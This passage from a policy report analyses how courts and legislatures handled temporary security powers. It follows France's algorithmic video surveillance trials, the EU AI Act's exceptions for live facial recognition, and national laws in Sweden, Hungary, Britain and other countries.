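| British detention of foreign suspects | 3 years | control orders, after 3 months | milder, but covered British citizens |
| Israeli phone tracking by cabinet decision | 7 weeks | a temporary statute, after 3 months | 21-day authorisations |
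| South Wales live facial recognition | 3 years 3 months | new police policies, from 2022 | written criteria for people and places |
| Hesse data analysis | 4 years 7 months | a revised state law, after 5 months | stricter conditions; other states followed |
| EU data retention | 8 years | national laws, some within months | varied; courts struck down several |
| US bulk phone records | 9 years | USA Freedom Act, after 4 weeks | companies kept the records |

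The median delay before a ruling was about four years, so a power designed for a two-year crisis would usually end before a court judged it. The median would be longer without Israel, where judges acted within days of the first petitions. Governments moved much faster after losing, and those that passed a new law mostly did so within five months. But France took fourteen months to let its intelligence algorithms use web addresses again after decision 2025-885 DC.

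The US Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on tariffs led to a similar substitution. President Trump had used a 1977 law on economic emergencies for a year to tax imports from most countries. On 20 February, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held by six votes to three that the law does not authorise tariffs. The same day Trump announced a 10 percent tariff under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section limits tariffs to 15 percent and to 150 days unless Congress extends them, and the original tariffs had no such limits.

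In most of the six cases, the new power restricted people less than the one the court had rejected, or came with stricter conditions, so the rulings had some effect. Control orders, for example, were less restrictive than detention in Belmarsh, and the US phone records stayed with the companies. But the rulings seldom ended a power. Israel's phone tracking and the American records programme have both ended, and in each case a legislature or an agency took the final step after the court ruled.

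These cases probably make governments look more persistent than they are. Ministers have the most reason to replace a power they care about, and they are also more likely to defend it in the highest court. When a police force drops a system after a lawyer's letter, there is almost no record of it. Courts may also influence laws that nobody challenges, as when Bavaria's minister promised to follow a ruling against two other states.

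### What judges accept and what they check

Courts rarely reject a government's claim that an emergency exists. Eight of nine Law Lords accepted the British government's claim in 2004, and the European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2009 that governments should have wide discretion to decide whether there is an emergency. It noted that Britain was the only member state to suspend Article 5 because of al-Qaeda, but did not treat this as decisive. It also held that an emergency can last for many years. Israel's judges accepted an epidemic as a threat to national security, and the American tariff ruling was based on what the 1977 law allowed, not on whether Trump's emergencies were genuine.

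Judges defer on this point because ministers know more than they do about secret threats, and because a judge who wrongly finds no danger may share the blame for an attack. Judges are more confident about whether a measure fits its stated purpose, whether the legislature approved it, and whether its rules state what officers may not do. The Law Lords, for example, needed no secret intelligence to see that a dangerous suspect could leave for France.

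For police AI exceptions, this implies that a judge will probably accept an official forecast of a terrorist attack but can insist on limits of time and place. A government could also fix most of the defects that judges found in these cases, and keep the technology, by passing a statute, listing the permitted locations or raising a threshold. A ruling that a use is disproportionate in itself is harder to draft around, and that was the strongest part of the Lords' decision in 2004. But the Court of Appeal's refusal to add up small harms makes such a ruling unlikely for live facial recognition in Britain.

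### Public and secret hearings

The American records programme lasted nine years partly because nobody outside the government could argue against it. The secret court heard only the government's side, so it depended on the government to point out the weaknesses in its own argument, and nobody else could appeal against an interpretation they had never heard of. The secret court system did not always side with the government, and in 2023 its appeals court refused to extend Section 702 to a data centre.

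Public courts also hear secret evidence. Britain's tribunal for terrorism suspects appoints lawyers with security clearance, known as special advocates, to challenge evidence the suspect is not allowed to see. Israel's judges heard classified data on the Omicron tracking without the petitioners present. But in both countries the legal reasoning was public, so opponents could attack it in parliament or in a later case.

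A judge who authorises live facial recognition under the AI Act will hear only from the police. If one judge reads "missing persons" to include asylum seekers who have left their accommodation, others may follow. The annual reports will give the number of judges' decisions, but the Act does not require judges to publish their reasons. Unless national law requires it, a wider reading may first come to light when officers stop someone because of it, and that person would have to find out why they were stopped before they could challenge it.

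## France's experiment with algorithmic video surveillance

In 2023, the French Parliament created a temporary exception for algorithmic video surveillance, software that looks for predefined events in camera images, such as a fire or an abandoned bag, without identifying anyone. Parliament let the exception lapse in 2025, revived it in March 2026 and voted to widen it four months later.

Because the software does not identify people, the AI Act's ban on live identification does not cover it. But in 2022 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, concluded that police needed a specific law to use such software on street cameras. Like the exceptions in the AI Act, the French trial is therefore limited to a few serious purposes and subject to conditions, but unlike them it has an end date.

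### The law of May 2023

Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympic and Paralympic Games allowed software to analyse images from CCTV cameras and drones until 31 March 2025. It applied only to sporting, recreational or cultural events whose size or circumstances exposed them to a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The software could also cover the surroundings of the venues, public transport vehicles and stations, and the roads leading to them.

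Parliament did not write down what the software could look for. The government did so in a decree of August 2023, which lists eight events:

- an abandoned object;
- the presence or use of a weapon;
- a person or vehicle moving against the normal direction of traffic;
- a person or vehicle entering a forbidden or sensitive area;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
- a crowd movement;
- too many people in one place;
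- the start of a fire.

Left-wing deputies challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, partly because it omitted this list. The Council allowed the government to set the list by decree, provided that each event on it actually indicated a risk of terrorism or serious harm (Conseil constitutionnel, *Décision n° 2023-850 DC*, 2023). The government can therefore lengthen the list without parliament's approval, although it must first consult the CNIL.

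The deputies also argued that software could not detect some of these events without using biometric data. The law bans facial recognition, biometric identification and the use of biometric data, and it forbids automatic links to other databases of personal information. However, it counts physical or behavioural characteristics as biometric data only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Software may therefore lawfully analyse the posture of a man lying on a station platform as long as it cannot tell who he is. Campaigners such as La Quadrature du Net still call this biometric surveillance. The Council left it to the government to ensure that software could detect every event on the list without biometric data.

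The prefect, the official who represents the government in a French department, had to approve each use. The prefect had to give reasons and specify the event, the area, the duration and who was responsible for the system. The length of a permit had to be proportionate to the length of the event and could not exceed a month, though the prefect could renew the permit if the conditions still held. The law said the prefect "may" end a permit once the reasons for it had gone, but the Council upheld the law only on the condition that prefects be required to do so.

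Anyone affected could ask an administrative judge to urgently suspend a permit, but no judge or independent body had to approve it beforehand. In Paris, the prefect who signs the permits is also the head of the city's police.

Critics said from the start that the Games were a pretext. In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 22 mars 2023* (2023), the Green deputy Sandra Regol put the word "experiment" in several sets of quotation marks, because the bill would apply to all kinds of events and continue well after the Games. The bill then ran to December 2024, and the final law added three months. Deputies repeated the objection before the Council, and the judges replied that the trial was not meant only for the Games. Despite the law's title, the trial was therefore never limited to the Olympics, and using it at other events did not widen its scope.

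### What the evaluation found

The government had chosen its suppliers, including the French firm Wintics, by January 2024. The Paris police and the transport operators SNCF and RATP began using the software that spring, about three months before the Games opened. They and other users then ran it at events unrelated to the Olympics. La Quadrature du Net lists Taylor Swift's Paris concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain football matches as proof that prefects read the risk condition very broadly.

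The concerts are a weak example, because three months later Austrian police foiled a plot to attack Swift's shows in Vienna. But the group has a point about the condition. If a large audience is enough to create a particular risk, nearly every big concert and football match qualifies.

A committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a senior administrative judge, carried out the independent evaluation that the law required. Its report, which became public in January 2025, found uneven results that depended heavily on the user, the place and the position of the cameras.

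The software was best at detecting people or vehicles that entered a forbidden area or moved in the wrong direction. Both tasks are fairly simple, since an operator can draw a line on the picture and the software has to detect something crossing it. Results for crowd density were more mixed, because the software had trouble counting people when there were too many of them. It performed poorly at detecting abandoned objects. At the SNCF, it raised 270 alerts for them, of which 62 percent were false and only 21, or about 8 percent, were useful to staff. The remaining 80 or so were neither false nor useful. For crowd movements, falls, fires and weapons, the results were poor or there were too few cases to draw a conclusion.

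Alert counts also leave out what the software missed. A station manager knows how many times the system wrongly reported a bag, but not how many bags it overlooked, unless someone reviews the footage. The trial provided little evidence about the software's use against terrorism, its gravest purpose, because terrorists did not attack the events where it was running. The trial could only measure how well the software handled bags, barriers and crowds.

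### The extension that failed

Officials began arguing for an extension before the committee reported. In September 2024 Laurent Nuñez, then the Paris police prefect, told deputies that the results were positive. In early 2025 the government amended a bill on public transport security to extend the experiment into 2027, and parliament passed it.

The trial expired on 31 March 2025, while the law extending it was still before the Constitutional Council. On 24 April the Council struck down the extension in decision 2025-878 DC. According to a legal brief by La Quadrature du Net (2025), the judges found that the amendment had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill on transport security. Article 45 of the French constitution requires such a link, to stop governments from adding unrelated measures to a bill during its passage. This was a strict reading of the rule, given that the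 trial had covered trains and stations.

The ruling was about procedure, so it left open whether the software worked well enough to justify its effect on privacy. But it left police without a legal basis for using the software for almost a year, although a majority in parliament had voted to continue. The power lapsed because the government had put its extension in the wrong bill, whereas most of the temporary powers that lapsed elsewhere did so because the government lacked the votes or no longer wanted them.

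### Revival for the Winter Games

The French Alps will host the Winter Olympics in February 2030, and a bill on organising those Games gave the government a more suitable way to restart the trial. The law of 20 March 2026 did so and set a new end date of 31 December 2027, more than two years before the Games the trial was supposed to help protect.

The member who presented the bill to the law committee of the Assemblée nationale said that experience from 2024 showed there had been too little time, and that users needed to start earlier than they had then. The software was one of her two main examples. This is a fair reading of the first trial, which lasted nearly two years on paper but included only about a year of actual use. Her argument supports allowing more time, but not using the software in more places.

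The 2023 law had allowed security checks on temporary workers in sensitive transport jobs, but only from 1 May to 15 September 2024. The bill also made these checks permanent, according to the committee report published by the Assemblée nationale. The camera trial, which drew far more opposition, got only another temporary term. In December 2025, the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme attacked the bill's security articles as a whole in *Projet de loi « Jeux olympiques et paralympiques 2030 »* (2025), warning of serious violations of fundamental freedoms.

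### The RIPOST law

Nuñez, by then interior minister, was already promoting a bill that would extend the trial again. The bill, known as RIPOST, targeted everyday disorder such as illegal raves, firework attacks and street racing. Article 19 dealt with the cameras, and the heading in the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* described it as an extension and a widening of the trial.

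Deputies removed the article at an earlier stage, but the government restored it during the lower-house debate through *Amendement n°907* (Assemblée nationale, 2026). The final wording, printed in *Réponses immédiates aux phénomènes troublant l’ordre public, la sécurité et la tranquillité* (Assemblée nationale, 2026), dates from 21 July, when the trial revived in March still had 17 months to run.

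On 14 August 2026 the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law in decision 2026-915 DC but struck down several parts, as reported in RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The camera article survived and became Article 50 of the published law. *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d’azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026), published by Banque des Territoires, a news service for local authorities, noted that the law's main measures remained intact.

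| | Law of May 2023 | RIPOST text of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End date | 31 March 2025 | 31 December 2030 |
| Places | sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk, with their surroundings and transport | the same, plus other events at particular risk, and buildings and public places on a minister's list, with their surroundings |
| Purpose | protecting those events against terrorism and serious harm to people | preventing terrorism and serious harm to people |
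| Length of a permit | up to one month, renewable | events: up to one month, renewable; listed places at permanent risk: as long as their CCTV permit; listed places in exceptional circumstances: up to three months, renewable |
| Who acts on alerts | six named services | "the competent security services" |
| Biometrics | banned | banned |
| Theft and damage to property | excluded | excluded |

The biggest change is the shift from events to places. The reason for scanning a crowd used to end with the concert, but a building at risk "by its nature" stays at risk. The interior minister decides which buildings and places go on the list, so he can widen the exception further by ministerial order. La Quadrature du Net pointed out in September that nobody outside the government knew yet what the list would contain, and that it could affect every town in France. The government gave a tourist site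 as an example.

CCTV permits in France normally last five years, so under the July wording a prefect could approve the software at a listed site once, in September 2026, for the rest of the trial, which ends in December 2030. Under the old one-month limit, the prefect would have had to justify a new permit about 52 times. La Quadrature du Net's summary of the published law mentions only the three-month permits, which would still require about 18 decisions. The group expects prefects to renew them for as long as the threat lasts, which in practice could mean almost permanently.

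Event permits changed less. They can still last only a month, but the clause on duration no longer requires a permit to be proportionate to the length of the event. The prefect must still find the use as a whole proportionate. Parliament also wrote a slightly weaker version of the Council's 2023 condition into the law. Prefects must suspend a permit as soon as the reasons for it no longer exist, whereas the Council had required them to end it.

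The 2023 law listed who could use the software: the national police, the gendarmerie, the fire and rescue services, municipal police, and the security staff of the SNCF and RATP. The new text replaces this list with a general phrase and lets the decree choose the services. Supporters rarely mentioned this change, which is easy to miss but could matter a good deal if the government wants other operators to join.

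### Are the purposes really the same?

In its amendment, the government wrote that the extension strictly maintains the trial's purposes of preventing terrorism and serious harm to people. This is accurate about the risks covered, since the extension did not add drug dealing or burglary. Parliament did, however, add drug trafficking to the purposes of the algorithms that scan communications data.

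But the 2023 law allowed the software only to protect events that were particularly exposed to those risks, and the Conseil constitutionnel relied on this limit when it upheld the law. The 2026 text covers equally grave risks but makes preventing them a purpose in itself, so police may use the software on many more occasions, at events and elsewhere.

### Limits that held

The 2026 article amends six paragraphs of the 2023 article but not the one that bans biometrics. The ban on automatic links with other databases also remains, as does the rule that no decision about a person may be based on an alert alone.

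The RIPOST law's limit on one kind of surveillance does little to restrain another, because other parts of the law help the police identify people by their cars. La Quadrature du Net reports that Articles 44 and 45 extend the storage of data from number-plate readers to one year, let officials consult it outside a criminal investigation, and allow intelligence services to run algorithms on drivers' journeys.

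Shops also narrowly stayed outside the trial. Paul Midy, a deputy from President Macron's party, wants to legalise software that detects shoplifters' gestures. A joint committee of the two houses dropped his proposal from the RIPOST law. His separate bill, as set out in *Amendement n° CL28* (Midy, 2026), would allow a trial until 31 December 2031, solely to prevent theft, in places open to the public that are particularly exposed to assault or theft. The Assemblée nationale passed the bill, but it has since stalled.

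Midy's proposal moves from grave dangers to petty crime, as people who expect widening usually predict. It keeps almost the whole structure of the 2023 exception, including predetermined events, real-time detection, notice to the public and an end date, but gives it a new purpose. A committee report of the Assemblée nationale notes that a 1995 law already lets shops install cameras against theft, so supporters can present the software as an addition to a long-accepted practice. According to La Quadrature du Net, software of this kind is already widely used in shops, although both the CNIL and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, have found it illegal.

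The exclusion covers theft, not shops themselves. The minister's list can include any place open to the public, so he could add a large shopping centre as a possible terrorist target. The software could then report a fire or a weapon there, but not a theft.

Deputies also considered a wording, printed by the Assemblée nationale, that would have expressly included public roads. The final text omits them but covers the "surroundings" of each listed place, without saying how far these extend.

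### Reasons and replies

The government wants to test the software more often and in more varied settings, so that the final evaluation has more evidence to draw on. The idea came from Françoise Dumont and Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie's Senate inquiry into the 2023 law. Amendment n°907 gives the example of an international summit, which the old wording excluded because it is not a sporting, recreational or cultural event. A summit is an obvious target for terrorists, so the old limit was hard to justify by the level of danger.

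Other supporters went further, claiming in one amendment published by the Assemblée nationale that the Olympic trial had shown the software's operational value for detecting risky situations in large gatherings, and that permanent sites were the natural next step. The Vigouroux committee's results support the claim of operational value for intrusions and wrong-way movement, but hardly for abandoned objects. Parliament could have continued the trial only for the tasks that went well. Instead, it again let the government choose by decree which events the software may detect, so the weakest uses can continue alongside the best ones.

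The opponents' amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, objected to both the later end date and the inclusion of permanent sites. La Quadrature du Net says it is no longer plausible to call the scheme an experiment. If the exception runs to its new end date, it will have been in force for about six years and eight months, excluding the gap, compared with 22 months under the original law.

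Calling the scheme a trial also has legal consequences. In 2023 the Constitutional Council held that before making the scheme permanent, parliament must draw lessons from the evaluation and weigh the software's effectiveness against its effect on privacy. The Council could then review the scheme again in light of that assessment. As long as parliament labels each new law a trial, it can argue that this requirement does not yet apply.

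Good results were a reason to extend the trial to new places and poor ones were a reason to keep testing, so it is hard to think of a finding that would have ended it. Supporters can reasonably say that mixed results call for more testing, particularly when the first users had so little time, but the 2026 text does not say what level of false alerts would count as failure. In September, La Quadrature du Net asked whether the government would even reappoint the committee whose report had cast doubt on the software.

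## Facial recognition exceptions since 2020

Most laws that restrict police facial recognition with exceptions date from 2020 or later. The EU's AI Act is the easiest to trace because the EU institutions published their drafts and votes, so anyone can check whether its exceptions grew or shrank before it passed.

### The bargaining over Article 5

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The draft banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find victims, prevent threats or find suspects. These exceptions were similar to those in the final law. The exception for suspects covered all 32 offences on the European arrest warrant list, provided that national law set a maximum prison sentence of at least three years for the offence. The list includes swindling, forging official documents and trafficking in stolen vehicles, so police could have used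 live facial recognition to search a railway station for a suspected forger.

In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted a position that widened the exceptions. It added any other offence carrying at least five years in prison under national law, dropped the requirement that a threat to life be imminent, and let police look for people who still had a sentence to serve.

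The European Parliament, by contrast, voted on 14 June 2023 for a text that banned live biometric identification in public places, by companies as well as police. The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. The text would have let police search recorded footage only with a judge's approval and after a serious crime. The European People's Party, the largest group, tried and failed to restore exceptions to the live ban for missing children and terrorist attacks.

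Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 9 December 2023.

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | any specific potential victim of crime, including missing children | no exception | victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and any missing person |
| Threats | an imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack | no exception | the same, but a terrorist threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable |
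| Suspects | 32 offences, maximum sentence of at least three years | no exception | 16 offences, at least four years |
| Carrying out a sentence | not mentioned | no exception | included |
| Urgent use | approval during or after use, no deadline | no exception | request within 24 hours |

The final list is half as long as the proposal's. It drops money laundering, computer crime, arson, extortion, fraud, corruption and helping people enter a country illegally. The final Act also requires an impact assessment and registration, which the proposal did not. But it is wider than the proposal in covering missing adults who may not be victims of any crime, and people who have yet to serve a sentence.

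The Parliament held to a total ban as its negotiating position for less than six months. That position may still have shortened the list of exceptions, because the governments had started with a longer list than the Commission's and ended with a shorter one. These changes don't count as widening or narrowing in the strict sense, since no exception was in force yet, but they show that a list can shrink when the law needs the agreement of an institution that dislikes the list.

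### Sweden's law, clause by clause

In 2026 Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, passed the national law that Article 5 requires, and it took effect on 1 July. Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* links the law to gang violence that killed 23 bystanders and wounded 30 over three years. The purposes in the table come from the Riksdag's summary, *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*.

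| | Article 5 | Sweden | Compared with the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | abduction, trafficking, sexual exploitation | kidnapping, trafficking, "human exploitation" | possibly wider |
| Missing persons | anyone missing | only if police suspect a crime | narrower |
| Threats to life | specific, substantial and imminent | imminent risk that a particular person will commit a serious crime endangering life or safety | similar |
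| Terrorist attack | genuine threat, present or foreseeable | no separate clause | narrower |
| Suspects | an Annex II offence with a maximum of four years or more | reasonable suspicion of a serious crime with a maximum of four years or more, including attempt, preparation and conspiracy | the same threshold |
| Convicted persons | carrying out a criminal penalty | people sentenced for such a crime | the same, but clearer |
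| Approval | a judge or independent authority | a prosecutor or a court | open to dispute |
| Urgent use | request within 24 hours | request within 24 hours | the same |

Sweden's clause on convicted persons covers searches that Article 5 already allows. The Act refers to a person "suspected" of an offence, but lists the execution of a penalty among the permitted reasons for finding that person. Read literally, this makes little sense, because someone with a sentence to serve is no longer a suspect. Sweden resolved the problem by giving convicted people their own clause. If a man sentenced to six years for armed robbery fails to report to prison, for example, Swedish police can use facial recognition to look for him in a crowd.

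The lack of a terrorism clause has less effect than the narrower rule on missing persons. Preparing an attack is itself a serious crime, so police who learn of a plot months ahead can usually treat the plotter as a suspect. But Swedish police may not scan a town centre for a confused elderly man who has wandered away from a care home unless they suspect that somebody has harmed him, although the Act would have allowed Sweden's parliament to permit such a scan.

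The Riksdag's summary defines the suspects' crimes by their penalty and does not mention Annex II. Serious fraud carries up to six years in prison in Sweden, so it would pass the four-year test. But the AI Act applies directly in Sweden and limits what national law can allow. Fraud is not in the annex, so police may not scan for a fraud suspect even if the Swedish wording would permit it. "Human exploitation" raises a similar problem, because the Swedish offence of that name also covers forced labour and begging, while Article 5 mentions only sexual exploitation.

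The weakest point is who approves a scan. The Riksdag says a prosecutor or a court approves it, while Biometric Update mentions only a court. In March 2021, the EU Court of Justice held in *Prokuratuur*, an Estonian case, that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to approve police access to phone records. Swedish prosecutors lead most investigations of serious crimes, so a defence lawyer could use the same reasoning against a prosecutor's permit for a face scan.

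Biometric Update reports that the privacy regulator will supervise the system and that the police and the security service must each complete a rights impact assessment before first using it. Sweden has created a new exception rather than widened an existing one, and the exception is slightly narrower than EU law allows. After five months, it is too early to tell how the police will use it.

### Hungary and the petty offences

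Hungary quickly widened the text of an existing law. A 2015 act let police automatically compare a photograph with a national register of facial profiles. They could do this for any crime, and for petty offences (minor breaches that do not count as crimes) that can lead to confinement.

On 18 March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed an act that extended facial image comparison to all petty offences, according to *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026), a proposal for repeal by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group. The change took effect on 15 April. The official gazette, Magyar Közlöny, shows that the act deleted the words in one heading that limited it to offences punishable by confinement. Courts and petty offence authorities may now request a comparison with any facial image they hold or have recorded themselves.

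The same act banned assemblies that show homosexuality or gender change to minors. *Hungary*, a chronology of the country's legal changes (Wahl, 2025), reports that people who attend a banned march risk a fine of up to €500. Because the fine is the only penalty, the old confinement rule would have kept the marchers out of the system, so Hungary's parliament needed to remove that rule if it wanted police to identify them. Members of the European Parliament complained that the bill had passed in two days without consultation or debate.

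The Helsinki Committee says the declared aim was to make the Budapest Pride march impossible. Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, then upheld police bans on several marches, including the Pride march in Pécs, which also commemorated Holocaust victims. Budapest Pride went ahead anyway on 28 June 2025. The organisers first estimated that 100,000 to 200,000 people took part, and the police announced that they would take no action against participants. Observers saw facial recognition vans at both the Budapest and Pécs marches, according to *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* by ECNL, a legal organisation that supports civil society groups. Prosecutors charged the organisers rather than the participants.

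The extension breaches the AI Act only if the Hungarian system works in real time. EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, a legal analysis from a network of digital rights groups, argues that it does. Liberties, another rights network, reasons that the system is real-time because the police can use images they have just taken and a direct connection to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences identifies people automatically. A retrospective system uses footage recorded earlier and independently of the search.

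The opposite view is that an officer who sends in a still photograph is searching recorded material. Since the AI Act sets no maximum for the short delays that still count as "real-time", the answer probably depends on the case. If police photograph a marcher and receive a name while she is still on the bridge, the delay is hardly significant. If they submit the photograph three days later, the search is retrospective by any reading.

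Whether a comparison is labelled live or retrospective has large consequences. Taking part in a banned march is not listed in Annex II of the AI Act and carries no prison term, so live identification for that purpose would be unlawful. The Act's authorisation rule for recorded footage does not apply until December 2027. If the authorities treat on-the-spot comparisons as retrospective, their interpretation widens what the Act permits.

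The European Commission criticised the law. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it would not hesitate to act to protect EU law, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. More than 40 organisations signed an open letter asking the Commission to investigate. A year later, ECNL wrote that the use of facial recognition in Hungary remained unchallenged.

Hungarian voters then voted out the government on 12 April 2026, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament (Wahl, 2026, *Hungary*). Nine days later the EU Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law behind the assembly ban breaches EU law, and in June prosecutors dropped the charges against the organisers. The police did not ban Budapest Pride that year, although the assembly ban was still in force on the day of the march (Czene, 2026, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*).

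Repeal has been slower. RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026), a Hungarian television report, says that in June Magyar declared the government ready to amend the Pride law if professional or civil groups thought it necessary. Nine days after the broadcast, the Helsinki Committee and its partners asked parliament to restore the pre-2025 limits on facial recognition, and then to consult the public on which offences justify its use at all. Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) reports that parliament voted by 139 to 51 on 13 October to remove the anti-LGBT provisions of the 2021 law, but it describes no change to facial recognition. Wahl's chronology, which runs to mid-August, lists no repeal either. The extension to petty offences was therefore probably still in force at the start of December.

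The new government had the votes to make this change, since the same parliament amended the constitution in July, but it has a long list of reforms and may not have reached this one in seven months. The extension no longer applies to the march it was written for, but it still covers every other petty offence. In *A tiltakozás alapjog!*, a paper for the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, Hegyi (2026) points out that when a peaceful march overruns its announced time or place, police can open petty offence proceedings against the demonstrators, for example for breaking traffic rules, and identify them by their faces. Hegyi wants the system used at demonstrations only on people who commit violence.

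### Germany, Ireland, Denmark and Portugal

Germany's federal parliament debated a different use of the technology, searching the internet for a face. Kolain (2025), in *Regulatory sandboxes in law enforcement*, traces the debate to the case of Daniela Klette, an alleged left-wing terrorist who had been in hiding since the 1990s. At the end of 2023, journalists ran her wanted photograph through PimEyes, a commercial face search engine, and found her in pictures of a capoeira group in Berlin. Police, who had no legal power to make the same search, arrested her a few weeks later.

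After a terrorist attack in Solingen in 2024, the German government proposed letting federal police and the asylum authorities compare faces with images on the internet. The Bundestag passed both measures with added safeguards. The asylum authorities gained the power for cases where they have no other way to establish someone's identity, but the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, blocked the police measure. The conservatives, then in opposition, complained that the Bundestag had weakened the package.

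Ministers justified the power by citing a terrorist attack, but it ultimately applied to asylum seekers and was not given to the police who investigate terrorism. Kolain expects the asylum provision to reach the Federal Constitutional Court or the EU Court of Justice, because the AI Act bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. The blocked police measure is weak evidence that legislatures resist expansion, because the 2025 coalition agreement for the next federal government, led by the conservatives, included biometric internet searches for the security authorities.

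German states make most police law, and Hesse changed its police act in December 2024 to allow live facial recognition. In July 2025, police in Frankfurt began using it on cameras around the main station. They announced that they would search, with a judge's order, for missing persons, victims of abduction or trafficking, and people suspected of planning terrorism. They did not start with the broadest purpose EU law allows, the search for suspects in past crimes.

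In Ireland, the government dropped facial recognition on recorded footage from a 2023 law on police body cameras and prepared a separate bill that would allow it for a list of serious offences. Within days of a riot in Dublin in November 2023, the justice minister said she wanted to add riot and violent disorder to the list. The push to expand the list thus began while the bill was still a proposal, and it had not passed by the end of 2025.

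The AI Act's ban on live facial recognition does not bind Denmark in police matters. In 2024, after a series of gang shootings, the Danish government announced that police would be able to use facial recognition to investigate serious crime. The Act's Annex II would not stop a later parliament from extending this to minor crime, so Denmark is a useful comparison with Sweden over the next decade.

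When Portugal's parliament passed a law on police video surveillance in 2021, it removed the government's proposal for facial recognition and prohibited the systems from capturing biometric data. Under that law, Portuguese police could not use any of the exceptions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act.

### Britain, where there was no list to widen

Britain left the EU before the AI Act, and its parliament has never passed a statute on live facial recognition. The police have relied on common law, data protection law and their own policies. Since the *Bridges* ruling, they have had to set out in those policies whom they look for and where. Because there was no statutory exception to widen, all the growth has been in police use of the technology.

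Police in England and Wales sent out live facial recognition vans 63 times in 2023 and at least 256 times in 2024, when the cameras scanned about 4.7 million faces. The Home Office's consultation paper *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, published in December 2025, reports that the Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests as a direct result of the technology in the year to September 2025. The offences included rape, domestic abuse, knife crime, grievous bodily harm and robbery.

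The watchlists also include people wanted for much less serious offences. Computer Weekly reported that a parliamentary committee had asked about entries for shoplifting and unspecified traffic offences. The government replied that there was already a "comprehensive legal framework", but by the end of 2025 it had opened a consultation on a new one.

In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police moved from vans to fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. Over six months more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or roughly one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force plans to install similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

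The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) gives a more favourable account of the trial. It reports that overall crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent against the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21 percent. It gives no figures for a similar area without cameras, so it is unclear how much of the fall would have happened anyway. Those arrested included suspects wanted for rape and kidnap, the kind of case that Annex II allows.

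The Home Office announcement also describes a use that Article 5 would probably forbid. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or notification rules. They stopped the other 79, or 92 percent, to check on them. Those people may have been convicted of very serious crimes, but a person who has served a sentence and follows the rules is neither a suspect nor at large. Supporters can reply that registered offenders already accept supervision, and that seven arrests in one weekend is a useful result. Even so, the purpose has moved from finding wanted people to supervising known offenders.

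People on different sides of the argument wanted a law. Big Brother Watch (2026), the campaign group, told the consultation that the technology had spread without any specific legislation. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation agreed in *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) that the existing rules do not give the police confidence to use facial recognition or the public confidence that officers use it responsibly. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported that in June a group of digital rights organisations sent the Home Office what they considered the minimum protections.

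On 4 November 2026, the government replied to the consultation with the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), which promises a statute with specific powers and obligations, and an independent oversight body. The government also announced a code of practice and testing for bias, and said that the oversight body could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. In the same announcement, it mentioned an earlier £11 million investment to triple the number of vans.

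The plan does not limit police to listed crimes. The announcement says use must be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that police scan only where they believe wanted people could be present. It sets no minimum sentence, and "wanted" can cover both a murderer and a shoplifter who missed a court date. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said she would not expect police to use the technology over an unpaid parking fine (TechRadar, *Civil liberty groups say the UK police's live facial recognition tech is*), but her expectation does not bind later ministers.

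A list could still appear in the code or in the Police Reform Bill, which will contain the plan. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked what the tests of necessity and proportionality would be, and which rules would go in the act and which in the code. Rules in the code could be easier to widen, because ministers can usually revise a code with less scrutiny than an act. Webster also wants Parliament to be able to add other technologies later, because he expects facial recognition to spread to body cameras and drones.

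The framework would cover other public bodies in England and Wales as well as the police, including for some safeguarding work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). It is hard to say whether this would widen the exceptions, because the act would put limits into statute for the first time but also give a firm legal basis to practices that campaigners have been challenging in court.

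### American bans that acquired exceptions

American cities and states have older restrictions than the EU, and three of them changed early.

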